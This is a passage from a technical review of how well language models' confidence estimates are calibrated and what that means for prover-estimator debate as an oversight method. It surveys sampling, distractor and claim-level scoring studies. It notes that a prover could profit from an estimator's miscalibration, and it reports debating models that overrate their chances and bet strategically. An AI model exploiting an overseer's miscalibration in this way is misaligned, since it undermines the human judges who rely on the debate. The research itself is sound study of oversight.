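In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran and colleagues define semantic calibration and study whether these shares match how often the answers are correct. For each question, they sample many answers at temperature 1 and group them by meaning. The share of the largest group is the model's confidence, and the model counts as correct if that group has the right answer. The model is semantically calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that the largest group is right on 70% of the questions where it has a 70% share.

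The study tested models from the Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama families, with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters, on two sets of maths problems and two of factual questions. Each prompt included five worked examples and asked for a short phrase, a full sentence or step-by-step reasoning. The study drew 50 answers per question and covered over 650 combinations of model, answer style and dataset.

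Nearly all the pretrained models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a phrase or a sentence. Size made no clear difference, and even models with under a billion parameters did well. Small models answered fewer questions correctly, but their answers varied about as much as their accuracy warranted.

The proposed explanation starts from the training loss. Suppose a model gives its top answer a probability of 70% on certain two-answer questions but is right on only 60% of them. Its average logarithmic loss for choosing between the answers would be about 0.696. Lowering the top answer's probability to 60% would reduce that loss to about 0.673. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss.

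They then assume that pretraining finds any such improvement that is easy for the model to learn. A model writes one token at a time, so to make "1932" less likely, it has to change the probabilities of its first words. It can do this only if it can already estimate how likely it is to give each answer. Only the link between calibration and loss has a full proof. The other steps rest on weaker theorems and on experiments.

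One of those experiments used small add-ons for Qwen2.5 models, trained to predict the distribution of the model's own answers from a maths question alone. Models whose answers were easier to predict were also better calibrated. This test doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so an experimenter could run it on subclaims whose truth nobody has established.

The explanation also predicts that calibration should fail after reinforcement learning, which doesn't minimise this loss. Many post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. The ICLR 2026 abstract attributes this to "instruction-tuning procedures" in general, but the comparison of Mistral models suggests that preference training in particular is the cause.

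Step-by-step reasoning should also break calibration, because a model that has to work out an answer can't predict it beforehand. On maths problems, pretrained models that reasoned were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right but often made up only a modest share of the samples. Post-trained models that reasoned were underconfident on grade-school problems and overconfident on harder ones.

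The limited guarantee of calibration that pretrained models offer is hard to use in debate. It holds for direct answers, but repeated samples are most useful when the model reasons, and a capable estimator would normally be post-trained. For direct answers, a token probability is often enough and takes less compute. The guarantee also applies to the model's most frequent answer on familiar kinds of question, whereas Bob has to rate whatever Alice claims, which may be an answer his model rarely gives. Nakkiran and colleagues would expect even pretrained models to be poorly calibrated on TruthfulQA, because it collects common misconceptions and so isn't typical of the training text.

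### Comparing a claim with alternatives

Wang and Stengel-Eskin combine the model's ratings of claims with the frequency of its own answers. They start from an effect they call suggestibility, in which merely showing a model a claim can raise its confidence in it. For example, a model that has never heard of a person may give 60% to "she was born in 1980" and, in a separate conversation, 60% to "she was born in 1990". Suggestibility is an obvious risk in a debate where Alice writes every claim that Bob reads.

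Their method, Distractor-Normalized Coherence (DINCO), has the model generate rival claims, or distractors, and rate each one in a separate prompt. It then divides the original rating by the total:

$$f_{\text{norm}}(c_0) = \frac{f(c_0)}{\max\bigl(1,\; f(c_0) + \sum_i w_i\, f(c_i)\bigr)}$$

Here $f(c_0)$ is the model's rating of the main claim, $f(c_i)$ is its rating of distractor $i$, and $w_i$ is a weight between 0 and 1. The weight is low if the distractor repeats another one or doesn't contradict the main claim. A small model trained to recognise implication and contradiction supplies these weights.

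Suppose the model rates the claim that a bridge opened in 1932 at 0.9, and rates 1931 at 0.6 and 1930 at 0.5. The ratings total 2.0, so the 0.9 is divided by 2.0 to give 0.45. If the list also includes "during 1931", again rated 0.6, each version of 1931 gets half weight and the total doesn't change. If the model rates every rival near 0 and the total stays below 1, the 0.9 is left unchanged.

DINCO's final estimate is the average of this number and the self-consistency share. If three of five sampled answers are 1932, the estimate is $(0.45 + 0.60)/2 \approx 0.53$.

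The table compares three methods: DINCO with five distractors and five sampled answers, the token probability of "yes" when the model is asked if its answer is correct, and self-consistency with ten samples. The first four rows use questions from TriviaQA. The last two use SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be hard for advanced models.

| Model | ECE: token | ECE: ten samples | ECE: DINCO | AUROC: token | AUROC: ten samples | AUROC: DINCO |
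|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.240 | 0.236 | 0.097 | 0.817 | 0.785 | 0.879 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.387 | 0.233 | 0.177 | 0.720 | 0.780 | 0.835 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.189 | 0.065 | 0.044 | 0.826 | 0.808 | 0.864 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.300 | 0.303 | 0.121 | 0.702 | 0.713 | 0.817 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.547 | 0.220 | 0.089 | 0.644 | 0.750 | 0.786 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.409 | 0.170 | 0.088 | 0.617 | 0.748 | 0.762 |

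DINCO improves on both in every row, but it isn't always the best method. The probability of the whole answer text separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better for GPT-4.1 (0.800) and Gemini (0.773), and was better calibrated for the smallest Qwen model (0.104). That measure depends on answers having one standard wording, which an argument in a debate won't have.

DINCO also needs token probabilities to separate true answers from false ones well. Wang and Stengel-Eskin tested a version for closed interfaces, in which the model writes its ratings as numbers. Calibration was still better than with ten samples, but AUROC fell to 0.605 for GPT-4.1 and 0.697 for Gemini, well below self-consistency. Without token probabilities, counting repeated samples is therefore the better way to tell true answers from false ones.

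The claim that DINCO with ten calls is better calibrated than self-consistency with 100 samples comes from one model and one dataset, Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA. Self-consistency improved negligibly between 10 and 100 samples and never reached DINCO's calibration, although 100 samples took 7.6 times as much computation as DINCO's ten calls. At ten calls, DINCO takes 32% more computation than self-consistency because the model has to rate each distractor as well as write it. DINCO also gives finer estimates, with only 0.2% of pairs of questions receiving exactly the same confidence, compared with 17% for self-consistency with 100 samples.

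A test on biographies comes closer to judging the subclaims of a debate, though it had no opponent. The model wrote short biographies, and an automatic procedure split them into single statements and checked each against Wikipedia. For Qwen3-8B, DINCO's calibration error was 0.076, compared with 0.162 for self-consistency and 0.433 for the raw token probability. DINCO was no better than self-consistency at ranking true statements above false ones (AUROC 0.767 and 0.771). Most of the gain therefore came from correcting the scale of the probabilities, which an experimenter with labelled claims could also do in other ways.

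Many subclaims have no natural set of rivals. The only clear alternative to "this function is correct" is that it isn't. The same division still works with two claims. If a model gives 0.8 to the claim and 0.6 to its denial, the claim's probability becomes 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6), or about 0.57.

### Errors that every sample shares

More samples only bring the estimate closer to the share that the model would give in the long run. If that share is $q$, and $y$ is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, the expected squared error with $n$ runs is

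$$(q - y)^2 + \frac{q(1-q)}{n}$$

Only the second term depends on $n$. For a false claim that the model calls true 90% of the time, the expected error is 0.819 with ten runs and 0.810 with a thousand. Likewise, the standard error of 0.08 in the earlier example measures uncertainty about how often the model gives a particular verdict, and it can be tiny even when that verdict is wrong.

The runs are independent draws from the same distribution, and on some questions that distribution favours a wrong answer. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) found that the share of wrong consensus was 42–60% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. A simulation that gave every question the same error rate predicted at most 0.6% in three of four settings and 8.8% in the other. Real error rates vary by question, and a single plausible wrong option can attract nearly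 all the votes on some questions even when others cause no trouble.

*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) expresses the loss as an effective number of ratings, using the formula for correlated evidence. On the VerifyBench benchmark, ten ratings from the same model were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 ratings whose errors were independent. Across all 42 settings in the study, even an unlimited number of ratings would have been equivalent to only 1.04 to 3.13 such ratings. The results had no apparent relation to the model's size or to whether it reasoned by default.

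Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied the extreme case, which they call a self-consistent error. They recorded the model's preferred answer to a question and drew 15 more at temperature 0.5. They counted an error as self-consistent if all 16 answers were wrong and had the same meaning. Among Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or increased slightly.

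Semantic entropy separated right answers from inconsistent errors with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92, but on self-consistent errors it scored between 0.36 and 0.54, which is around chance or worse. The definition almost guarantees this, because entropy is at its lowest when every sample gives the same wrong answer, while some right answers vary a little and so have higher entropy. The AUROC for the token probability of "true" also fell, but only to between 0.53 and 0.75. So when Bob's model repeats a false answer in every run, asking it whether that answer is true can still give him some information that counting answers cannot.

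### Errors that different models share

If one model's samples share its mistakes, Bob could ask several models instead. How much this helps depends on how often the models are wrong about the same claims. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. They also trained small classifiers on a second model's internal activations as it read the first model's answer. Adding this evidence improved detection of self-consistent errors in every combination they tested.

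Other measurements are less encouraging. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice legal questions. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This is compatible with the 9.6% figure, which includes all the questions the larger Llama model got right, while the 87% counts only models that failed. A second model helps when it knows something the first one doesn't. If neither knows the answer, they tend to choose the same wrong option, at least when someone has written plausible options for them, as a prover in a debate does.

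A majority vote can be less accurate than its best member. In Kohli (2026), *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine models from seven families judged how two sentences relate (for example, whether one follows from the other) and which of two hypotheses better explains a situation. The label chosen by most of 100 human annotators counted as correct.

| Task | Models | Majority vote | Best single model |
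|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence relations (MNLI) | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence relations (SNLI) | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Better explanation (AlphaNLI) | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |

At least one model was right on 98.4% of the legal questions, but an experimenter without the answers can't tell which one. The experimenter may not know which model is best either, so the vote could still beat a model picked at random.

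On MNLI, Kohli's nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes, and the first five alone were equivalent to 1.96. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while a calculation that assumes independence would have given 99.99%. If Bob turned nine matching verdicts into a probability of 0.9999, he would be badly overconfident.

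Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree. This could exaggerate the shared errors, because a model that departs from a narrow human majority hasn't clearly made a mistake. But the effective number was also about 2.0 on RewardBench, where models pick the better of two responses.

Using more accurate models doesn't make their errors independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which covers 349 models in its largest dataset, found that more accurate models were more likely to give the same answer when both were wrong. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found the same pattern in recent models on RewardBench. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of the response pairs, but the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, which makes the three models equivalent to 1.41 independent judges.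 For five small open-weight models given the same kind of prompt, the correlation was 0.20. Mixing providers made little difference. The average correlation was 0.42 between models from different providers and 0.40 among three Gemini models.

Errors overlapped least between strong and weak models, with a correlation of 0.07. Adding the five small models to six advanced ones doubled the effective number, from 1.88 to 3.83, but didn't reliably improve the vote. The mixed panel scored 91.5% on RewardBench, compared with 93.3% for the three models from different companies. On a set of safety judgements, the mixed panel scored 71.3% and those three scored 68.0%. Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring both accuracy and shared mistakes on a small set of trusted examples before choosing how to combine votes.

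None of these experiments involved a debate, but shared errors would also weaken Brown-Cohen and colleagues' proposed comparison of the two debaters' estimates. Both models could assign the same false claim a probability of 0.95, and the error would then be exposed only if the debate ended on that claim and the human judge rejected it.

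## Rating single claims inside a longer argument

A benchmark question stands alone, but a debate subclaim is part of a text that argues for it. Take a short argument that a backup will fit on a disk:

1. The database holds 40 million records of 500 bytes each, so it takes up 25 gigabytes.
2. The backup stores two copies of the database, so it needs 50 gigabytes.
3. The disk has 100 gigabytes free, so the backup fits.

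Step 1 is wrong because the database takes up 20 gigabytes. Step 2 follows from step 1 but is also false, and the conclusion is true anyway. An estimator rating step 2 could judge whether it is true, whether it follows from what came before, or whether the argument will reach the right answer. The right probability is close to 0 for the first question and close to 1 for the other two.

### Cutting the text into claims

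In prover-estimator debate, Alice writes the subclaims herself, but an experimenter who starts from ordinary prose must first divide it into steps. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) instructs a model to do this, with exactly one calculation, factual claim or deduction per step. The model must also write out any step the original skipped, without changing the values or the conclusion. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that long reasoning texts have no clean boundaries between steps, which makes them harder to divide.

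Rating a long text sentence by sentence gives different results from rating it claim by claim. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, checked biographies written by Gemini 2.5 Flash against Wikipedia. About 72% of the single claims were correct, but only 46% of the sentences, which typically contain several claims. The paper's confidence scores also separated true from false less well for sentences than for claims.

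Very small claims have a different problem. They can be hard to test by answer sampling, which needs a question that the claim answers. Bouchard and colleagues give the example "Katherine Ryan was an actor". "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" doesn't work, because she was also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer, so a model could answer correctly without mentioning acting. "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" includes the claim in the prompt. The full sentence lists all five professions, so it can be turned into a question with one correct answer.

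### Judging a claim alone or in context

Researchers use different rules to judge a step that rests on an earlier mistake. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) describes a verifier for mathematical solutions that checks whether each step follows from the problem and the steps before it. Step 2 of the backup argument could pass this test. The labelling rules of *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about sound recordings, would count step 2 as wrong because it builds on an earlier error as if it were fact. Under those rules, a later step that only restates the error, without strengthening the wrong conclusion, still counts as correct.

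A model that reads the whole argument at once can confuse these questions. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (2025) gives an example in which a model accepts step 5 on the basis of step 4, which is invalid. The paper's method, ARES, checks the claims in order and uses only those it has found sound as premises for later ones. In the backup argument, it would drop step 1 and then test step 2 against the original figures, which don't support it. It would still accept step 3, since 40 gigabytes also fit.

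Bob needs the probability that a claim is true, because the human judge will rule on whether it is. If he gives step 2 a probability of 0.95 because it follows from step 1, a prover who knows about the mistake can call his number too high and gain 0.95 from the verdict. For the joint distribution, he also needs the probability of step 2 if step 1 is true and if it is false. He can't get the probability for the false case by removing step 1 from the argument. A reader who doesn't see step 1 may not know how large the database is, but a reader who assumes step 1 is false can rule out 25 gigabytes.

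An experimenter can also ask for all the numbers at once. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a study of how people check model answers, had a model give an uncertainty from 0% to 100% for the central claim and for each sub-argument. This takes a single prompt, but the model can adjust one number to fit another. Potash prevented this by using separate conversations.

### Likely wording and likely truth

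Multiplying the token probabilities in a sentence gives the probability that the model would write it, which differs from the probability that it is true. This calculation therefore can't replace asking the model how likely the claim is to be true.

A language model can give a false sentence a higher probability than a true one, even if it would rate their truth correctly when asked. Suppose someone asks which planet is the largest. "Of the planets, it is Jupiter that outsizes the rest" is true but oddly worded. If a model gives its ten words a geometric mean probability of 0.3, the whole sentence has a probability of about 6 in a million. "The largest planet is Saturn" is false but worded normally. If the model gives each of the first four words a probability of 0.8 and "Saturn" 0.02, the sentence has a probability of about 0.8%, more than a thousand times as high. The false sentence still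 scores higher after correcting for length, because its geometric mean is 0.38. Yet if someone asked whether each sentence was true, the same model might rate the first at 0.98 and the second at 0.03.

*Express Your Doubts* (2025) argues against basing probabilities about the world on token log-probabilities, because a language model is a distribution over strings of text. The objection also applies to the "true" or "false" token, which is text as well, but a true-or-false prompt leaves the model only two likely words, so wording affects the probability much less.

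Another remedy is to add up the probabilities of every wording with the same meaning. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) gives an example of two such wordings, "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents". Nobody can list every wording of a longer claim, so *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) tracks the probability that falls outside the listed meanings.

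### Claim-conditioned probability

Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, tried to remove the effect of wording one word at a time. They distinguished three sources of uncertainty about a model's next word: which fact to mention next, which synonym to use, and what the fact is, the only one of the three that bears on truth.

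Suppose a model has written "The court found that the contract was void", and these were its options for the last word:

| Next word | Probability | Compared with "void" |
|---|---|---|
| void | 0.30 | same meaning |
| invalid | 0.25 | same meaning |
| enforceable | 0.05 | contradicts it |
| signed | 0.25 | a different matter |
| ambiguous | 0.15 | a different matter |

A small model of the kind that DINCO uses to compare claims sorts the alternatives. The claim-conditioned probability of a word is

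$$\text{CCP} = \frac{\text{total probability of words with the same meaning}}{\text{total probability of words with the same or a contradictory meaning}}$$

The score for "void" here is 0.55/0.60, or about 0.92, although the model gave the word itself a probability of only 0.30. A claim's score is the product of its words' scores, with function words such as "the" counting as 1.

In the main test, four models wrote English biographies of famous people, GPT-4 split the biographies into claims, and an automatic checker compared each claim with Wikipedia. The table gives the AUROC for three ways of scoring the claims.

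| Model | Claim-conditioned probability | Probability of the claim's words | Probability of "True" when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Jais 13B | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.53 |

The correction improved the score in every row, but even the best score is modest. The automatic labels were also unreliable, matching human annotators' labels on only 77 of 100 sampled claims. When Fadeeva and colleagues used the human labels for that sample, claim-conditioned probability scored 0.78 and the "True" token scored 0.68. The models are old and mostly small, so the "True" token's low scores are little evidence of how it would perform with current ones.

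Fadeeva and colleagues didn't test calibration, and there is no reason to expect a product of word scores to be calibrated. Five content words scored at 0.95 each multiply to 0.77, and ten multiply to 0.60, so a longer claim gets a lower score even if it is no more doubtful.

The method also suits a writer better than a reader. It relies on the alternatives a model assigned probability to while writing, but Bob is reading Alice's text. He could run his own model over her words, but that would show how he might have continued her sentences. If she has already stated her conclusion, his model will assign high probability to words that repeat it, whether or not it is true.

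### Sampled scores for separate facts

Bouchard and colleagues compared ways of scoring the claims in a long answer by sampling. Five models from the Gemini 2.5, GPT-4o and Llama 4 families wrote biographies and short texts on science and geography, followed by ten more answers to each prompt. A small language model then estimated how strongly each of the new answers implies a given claim from the original. With $m$ new answers $y_1, \dots, y_m$, the confidence in claim $s$ is

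$$c(s) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} P(y_j \text{ implies } s)$$

If six of ten answers clearly imply the claim and four don't mention it, the score is about 0.6. A looser version, which counts every answer that doesn't contradict the claim, would give about 1. The stricter version ranked claims better for every model and both sets of texts, with an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.79. More complicated methods gained at most 0.01, and five samples worked about as well as ten. Turning each claim into its own question, which is the kind of answer sampling that Bob would use, scored only 0.56 to 0.65, partly because of problems like the one with Katherine Ryan.

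The scores were better at ranking claims than at giving calibrated probabilities. Expected calibration error was rarely below 0.1 and exceeded 0.6 for some methods. The scores were still useful for filtering. When Bouchard and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring half of Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographical claims, accuracy rose from 72% to about 90%.

The stricter version works in biographies because facts that a model mentions repeatedly are more likely to be true. That link could easily fail in a debate. Alice might support her answer with a true detail about a helper function that none of Bob's own arguments would mention, and he would give it a score near 0.

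Biographies and proofs also differ in how their claim scores should be combined. For a whole biography, the average score tracked accuracy better than the lowest score did. But a single wrong step can invalidate a proof, whereas one wrong date barely affects a biography's overall accuracy.

### Training a model to include confidence in its text

In *Linguistic Calibration of Language Models*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B to write paragraphs that contain phrases such as "I estimate with 75% confidence". They first sampled many paragraphs on a topic and had another model merge them into one, with a confidence for each claim based on how often it appeared. They then trained Llama to write such summaries directly. Next, a reader model used Llama's paragraph to assign probabilities to possible answers to a related question, and Llama's reward was the logarithm of the probability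 the reader assigned to the right answer. This is a proper scoring rule, so overstating confidence in a claim lowers Llama's reward on average if the reader relies on it.

The trivia results below measure the probabilities that a simulated reader derived from the text. The biography results measure the confidence attached to each claim. The model had no training on biographies.

| Model | Trivia: accuracy | Trivia: ECE | Biographies: accuracy | Biographies: ECE |
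|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, trained for accuracy | 63.3% | 0.367 | 39.9% | 0.601 |
| Llama 2 7B, first stage | 61.0% | 0.166 | 44.5% | 0.301 |
| Llama 2 7B, both stages | 64.7% | 0.108 | 46.8% | 0.266 |
| GPT-4, asked to include probabilities | 77.7% | 0.212 | 76.0% | 0.210 |

The top row makes the improvement look larger than it is. Its calibration error equals the share of wrong answers in both tests, as happens when a reader takes every unhedged statement as certain. Comparing the two stages is more informative. The second stage reduced the error from 0.166 to 0.108 on trivia, but only from 0.301 to 0.266 on biographies. Human readers of the trivia paragraphs had a similar error to the simulated readers, 0.116 after both stages.

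Band and colleagues attribute some of the higher accuracy on biographies to vaguer claims. For example, "He has had a profound impact on the sport" is easier to get right than a date. A prover with the same incentive could write subclaims that are likely to be true but do little to support the answer.

Later work attaches a confidence score to each part of the text. *LoVeC* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to write a score after each sentence. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) has the model list separate claims and score each one. It first trains the model to match its scores to whether the claims are correct, then trains it to be more accurate. Both methods address factual writing without a debate opponent.

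### Calibration for reasoning steps

Most step-by-step scores for mathematical reasoning come from process reward models, which rate partial solutions. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) interprets each rating as the probability that a given model will reach the correct final answer from that point. By this measure, the best reward models' ratings were often too high. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (2026) also describes them as overconfident.

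Bob needs the probability that a step is true, and even a perfectly calibrated rating of this kind wouldn't give him that. Step 1 of the backup argument is false, but it deserves a rating near 1 because the argument still reaches the right conclusion. A true step early in a hard proof may deserve a low rating because the model is unlikely to finish the proof.

The right rating also depends on who continues the solution. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) splits the error of a rating $r$ into two parts:

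$$r - q_2 = (r - q_1) + (q_1 - q_2)$$

Here $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the chances of success when two different solver models continue from the same step. If the reward model's rating is 0.9 and the chances are 0.8 and 0.5, the rating is 0.1 too high for the first solver, and switching to the second adds another 0.3 to the error, even though the truth of the step hasn't changed. In the paper's experiments, overestimation was worse on problems unlike the training data.

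*Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) has a similar mismatch. It reports that the calibration error of token log-probabilities rose from 0.186 at the start of the reasoning to 0.312 at step 7. But it had no labels for individual steps, so it compared each step's confidence with whether the final answer was right. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't measure whether the confidence in a step matches the chance that the step is correct.

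Rating steps separately can still help to detect errors. *Self-Evaluating LLMs for Multi-Step Tasks* (Mavi, Jaroria and Sun, 2025) found that it generally worked better than rating the whole answer on two sets of multi-step tasks, with a relative gain in AUROC of up to 15% (for example, from 0.70 to about 0.80). AUROC measures how well ratings separate correct responses from incorrect ones, so this gain doesn't show that the ratings were better calibrated.

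### Token probabilities in a two-agent debate

In *The Confident Liar*, an ACL student research workshop paper, Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026) recorded token probabilities while two models argued. A Constructor argues for a position, and an Auditor looks for flaws in it. A third model, the Synthesizer, reads the exchange and gives the final answer. The paper calls this multi-agent debate, although the Auditor is adversarial in only two of the three planned domains, and neither the Constructor nor the Auditor is trained to win.

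Keramati and colleagues plan to cover essay scoring, school mathematics and factual questions, but they report results only for essay scoring. For each trait in a scoring guide, the Constructor cites passages that show the essay's strengths, and the Auditor cites different passages that show its weaknesses. Neither may propose a score, so the recorded tokens are all part of the reasoning. GPT-4o mini played both roles.

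GPT-5 mini then rated each argument from 1 to 3 on whether it followed instructions, justified its claims and cited specific evidence. The model also flagged critical failures, such as invented evidence, severe contradictions or a breach of the assigned role, and any flag reduced the total score to 0. Its instructions were to rate only the reasoning and ignore whether the position was correct.

Both agents began with high token probabilities, which fell sharply within the first 50 tokens, then levelled off until they became erratic after about 550 tokens. While the probabilities were level, the Constructor's were about 0.05 higher than the Auditor's. The table shows how closely the token probabilities matched the judge's ratings. The first four rows are rank correlations, and the last is an AUROC.

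| Judge's rating | Constructor | Auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 0.384 | 0.170 |
| Justification | 0.319 | 0.231 |
| Evidence | 0.289 | 0.103 |
| Total score | 0.350 | 0.202 |
| Critical failure | 0.804 | 0.634 |

These figures are probably too high. Keramati and colleagues computed many summaries of the log-probabilities, such as the average, the spread and the slope over different parts of the text, and reported the strongest correlation for each of two essay sets. With 50 unrelated measures and 100 essays, the highest correlation would average about 0.23 by chance, more than most of the Auditor's values. With 1,000 essays, it would be about 0.07. Choosing the measure on one group of essays and reporting its correlation on another would be a fair test.

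Keramati and colleagues suggest that the Auditor's probabilities are lower because a critic can say a wider range of things. In Fadeeva and colleagues' terms, this is uncertainty about which claim to make next, which is unrelated to whether the criticism is right. Claim-conditioned probability should remove some of this uncertainty, but the experiment didn't include that measure.

Keramati and colleagues planned to compare both the token probabilities and the judge's ratings with the accuracy of the final answer, but they report neither comparison, so their results don't measure calibration. The results show only that one model's token probabilities were weakly to moderately related to another model's ratings of its reasoning.

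This experiment gives someone reading an argument step by step little reason to treat the probabilities of the argument's words as an estimate of truth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose comparing the two debaters using a separate true-or-false verdict after each step, which this experiment did not ask for. The planned mathematics test would come closer because the Auditor has to rework the steps, but the benchmark's reference answers cover only the final result, so someone would still have to label each step as true or false.

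## Debaters rating their own claims and chances

The token probabilities of an argument are weak evidence of whether it is true, but an experimenter can ask a debater directly how confident it is in its own side.

### Confidence in winning

Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, ran 60 policy debates among ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The six motions covered subjects such as carbon trading and recall elections for state governors. Each debate had an opening, a rebuttal and a closing speech, and neither side saw the other's speech for a round before writing its own. After each speech, the debater privately rated its chance of winning from 0 to 100 and gave its reasons.

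Exactly one side wins each debate, so debaters' calibrated ratings of their own chances must average 50%. The actual average was 72.9% after the opening speeches and 83.3% after the closing ones. Calibrated ratings also wouldn't rise on average during a debate, because a debater who could foresee the rise would already have included it in its first rating.

At the end of 61.7% of the debates, both sides rated their own chance of winning above 75%, and in every debate both rated it above 50%. Prasad and Nguyen call such pairs of ratings mathematically impossible, which is too strong for a single debate. Each side had written a closing speech that the other hadn't seen, so both could have had good reason to be optimistic, but this can't explain an average rating of 83%.

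In the other conditions, each model debated a copy of itself, which removed any difference in ability. Prasad and Nguyen varied what they told the models and whether the ratings were private.

| Condition | Opening | Rebuttal | Closing | Debates with both sides above 75% at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
| Copies, told that they are equally competent | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
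| Copies, told that their chance is exactly 50% | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% | 0% |
| Copies, with public ratings | 63.5% | 69.4% | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| Copies, asked to consider how the opponent could win | 67.0% | 68.2% | 70.1% | not reported |
| Copies, asked to reason from another perspective | 71.0% | 74.4% | 76.7% | not reported |
| Copies, told that the opponent is highly skilled | 63.9% | 67.5% | 70.6% | not reported |

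Telling the models they had a 50% chance of winning worked best, but it gave them the answer, which an experimenter will rarely know in advance. Their initial ratings averaged 50.0% but ranged by model from 36% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% for GPT-4o mini. The average still rose by seven points during the debates, although o3-mini and QwQ-32B finished with the same averages they started with.

The other prompts mostly slowed the rise in confidence but left the models overconfident. When models had to consider how their opponent could win, their ratings rose by only 3 points instead of 11, but they started higher and finished at 70.1%. With the prompt about perspectives, ratings rose by 5.7 points, yet the final average was higher than with no correction.

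The effect of making the ratings public is unclear. According to the results tables, these debaters weren't told about the 50% chance, and in that case making the ratings public made almost no difference. But the prompt printed in the appendix states the 50% chance. If the models received that prompt, making the ratings public raised the average opening rating from 50.0% to 63.5%.

Prasad and Nguyen also used a jury of six AI judges to try to determine who had actually won each debate. The jury was unanimous in only 38.3% of the debates and chose the side opposing the motion in 71.7%, so the researchers didn't rely on its verdicts. The study can therefore show that the ratings were too high on average, but not whether debaters with higher ratings won more often.

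The ratings also had a weakness as a measure of belief, because the prompt presented them as bets. Under the betting rules in the paper's appendix, a winner gains its own bet plus its opponent's, and a loser forfeits its bet. If a debater has a chance $p$ of winning, bets $b$ and faces an opponent's bet of $c$, its expected gain is

$$p(b + c) - (1-p)\,b = (2p-1)\,b + pc$$

This isn't a proper scoring rule, because a debater with a 51% chance does best to bet the maximum, and one with exactly a 50% chance expects the same gain whatever it bets. At least one debater reasoned this way and planned to bet the maximum because its copy would do the same. Another called the debate "very close" but decided to bet above 50 to show confidence. But another model compared the bets with the debaters' private reasoning and judged only 3.1% of the bets too high in the debates between different models, so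 strategic betting explains little of the 83%.

### A chance of winning and a probability of truth

Even a perfectly calibrated chance of winning isn't the probability that a claim is true. A policy motion may not be true or false at all, and a judge can get a factual claim wrong. Suppose a claim has a probability $t$ of being true and the judge reaches the right verdict with probability $a$, whichever side is right. The chance of winning for the debater who defends the claim is

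$$w = a\,t + (1-a)(1-t)$$

If the judge is right 70% of the time ($a = 0.7$) and the claim is 90% likely to be true ($t = 0.9$), its defender has a 66% chance of winning ($w = 0.66$). Even if the claim is certain to be true, that chance is only 70%. An experimenter who knew $a$ could calculate $t$ from $w$, but in practice $a$ depends on the subject, the judge and how persuasive each debater is. A skilled debater may reasonably expect to win with a claim it rates as false.

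In prover-estimator debate, a debater's chance of coming out ahead can also differ from the probability that her main claim is true. In the obfuscated argument with ten subclaims, Alice comes out ahead in nine debates out of ten if she says Bob's estimate of 0.9 is too low. She would be calibrated if she rated her chance of coming out ahead at 90%, even though her main claim is certainly false.

The test that Prasad and Nguyen used can't detect overconfidence in subclaims either, because two opponents' subclaims can all be true even though the opponents can't both win. Alice may be right that a repair is expensive while Bob is right that it is necessary. If both debaters rate their own subclaims at 0.95, someone has to check the subclaims to find out whether those ratings are too high.

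### Overconfidence in one's own text

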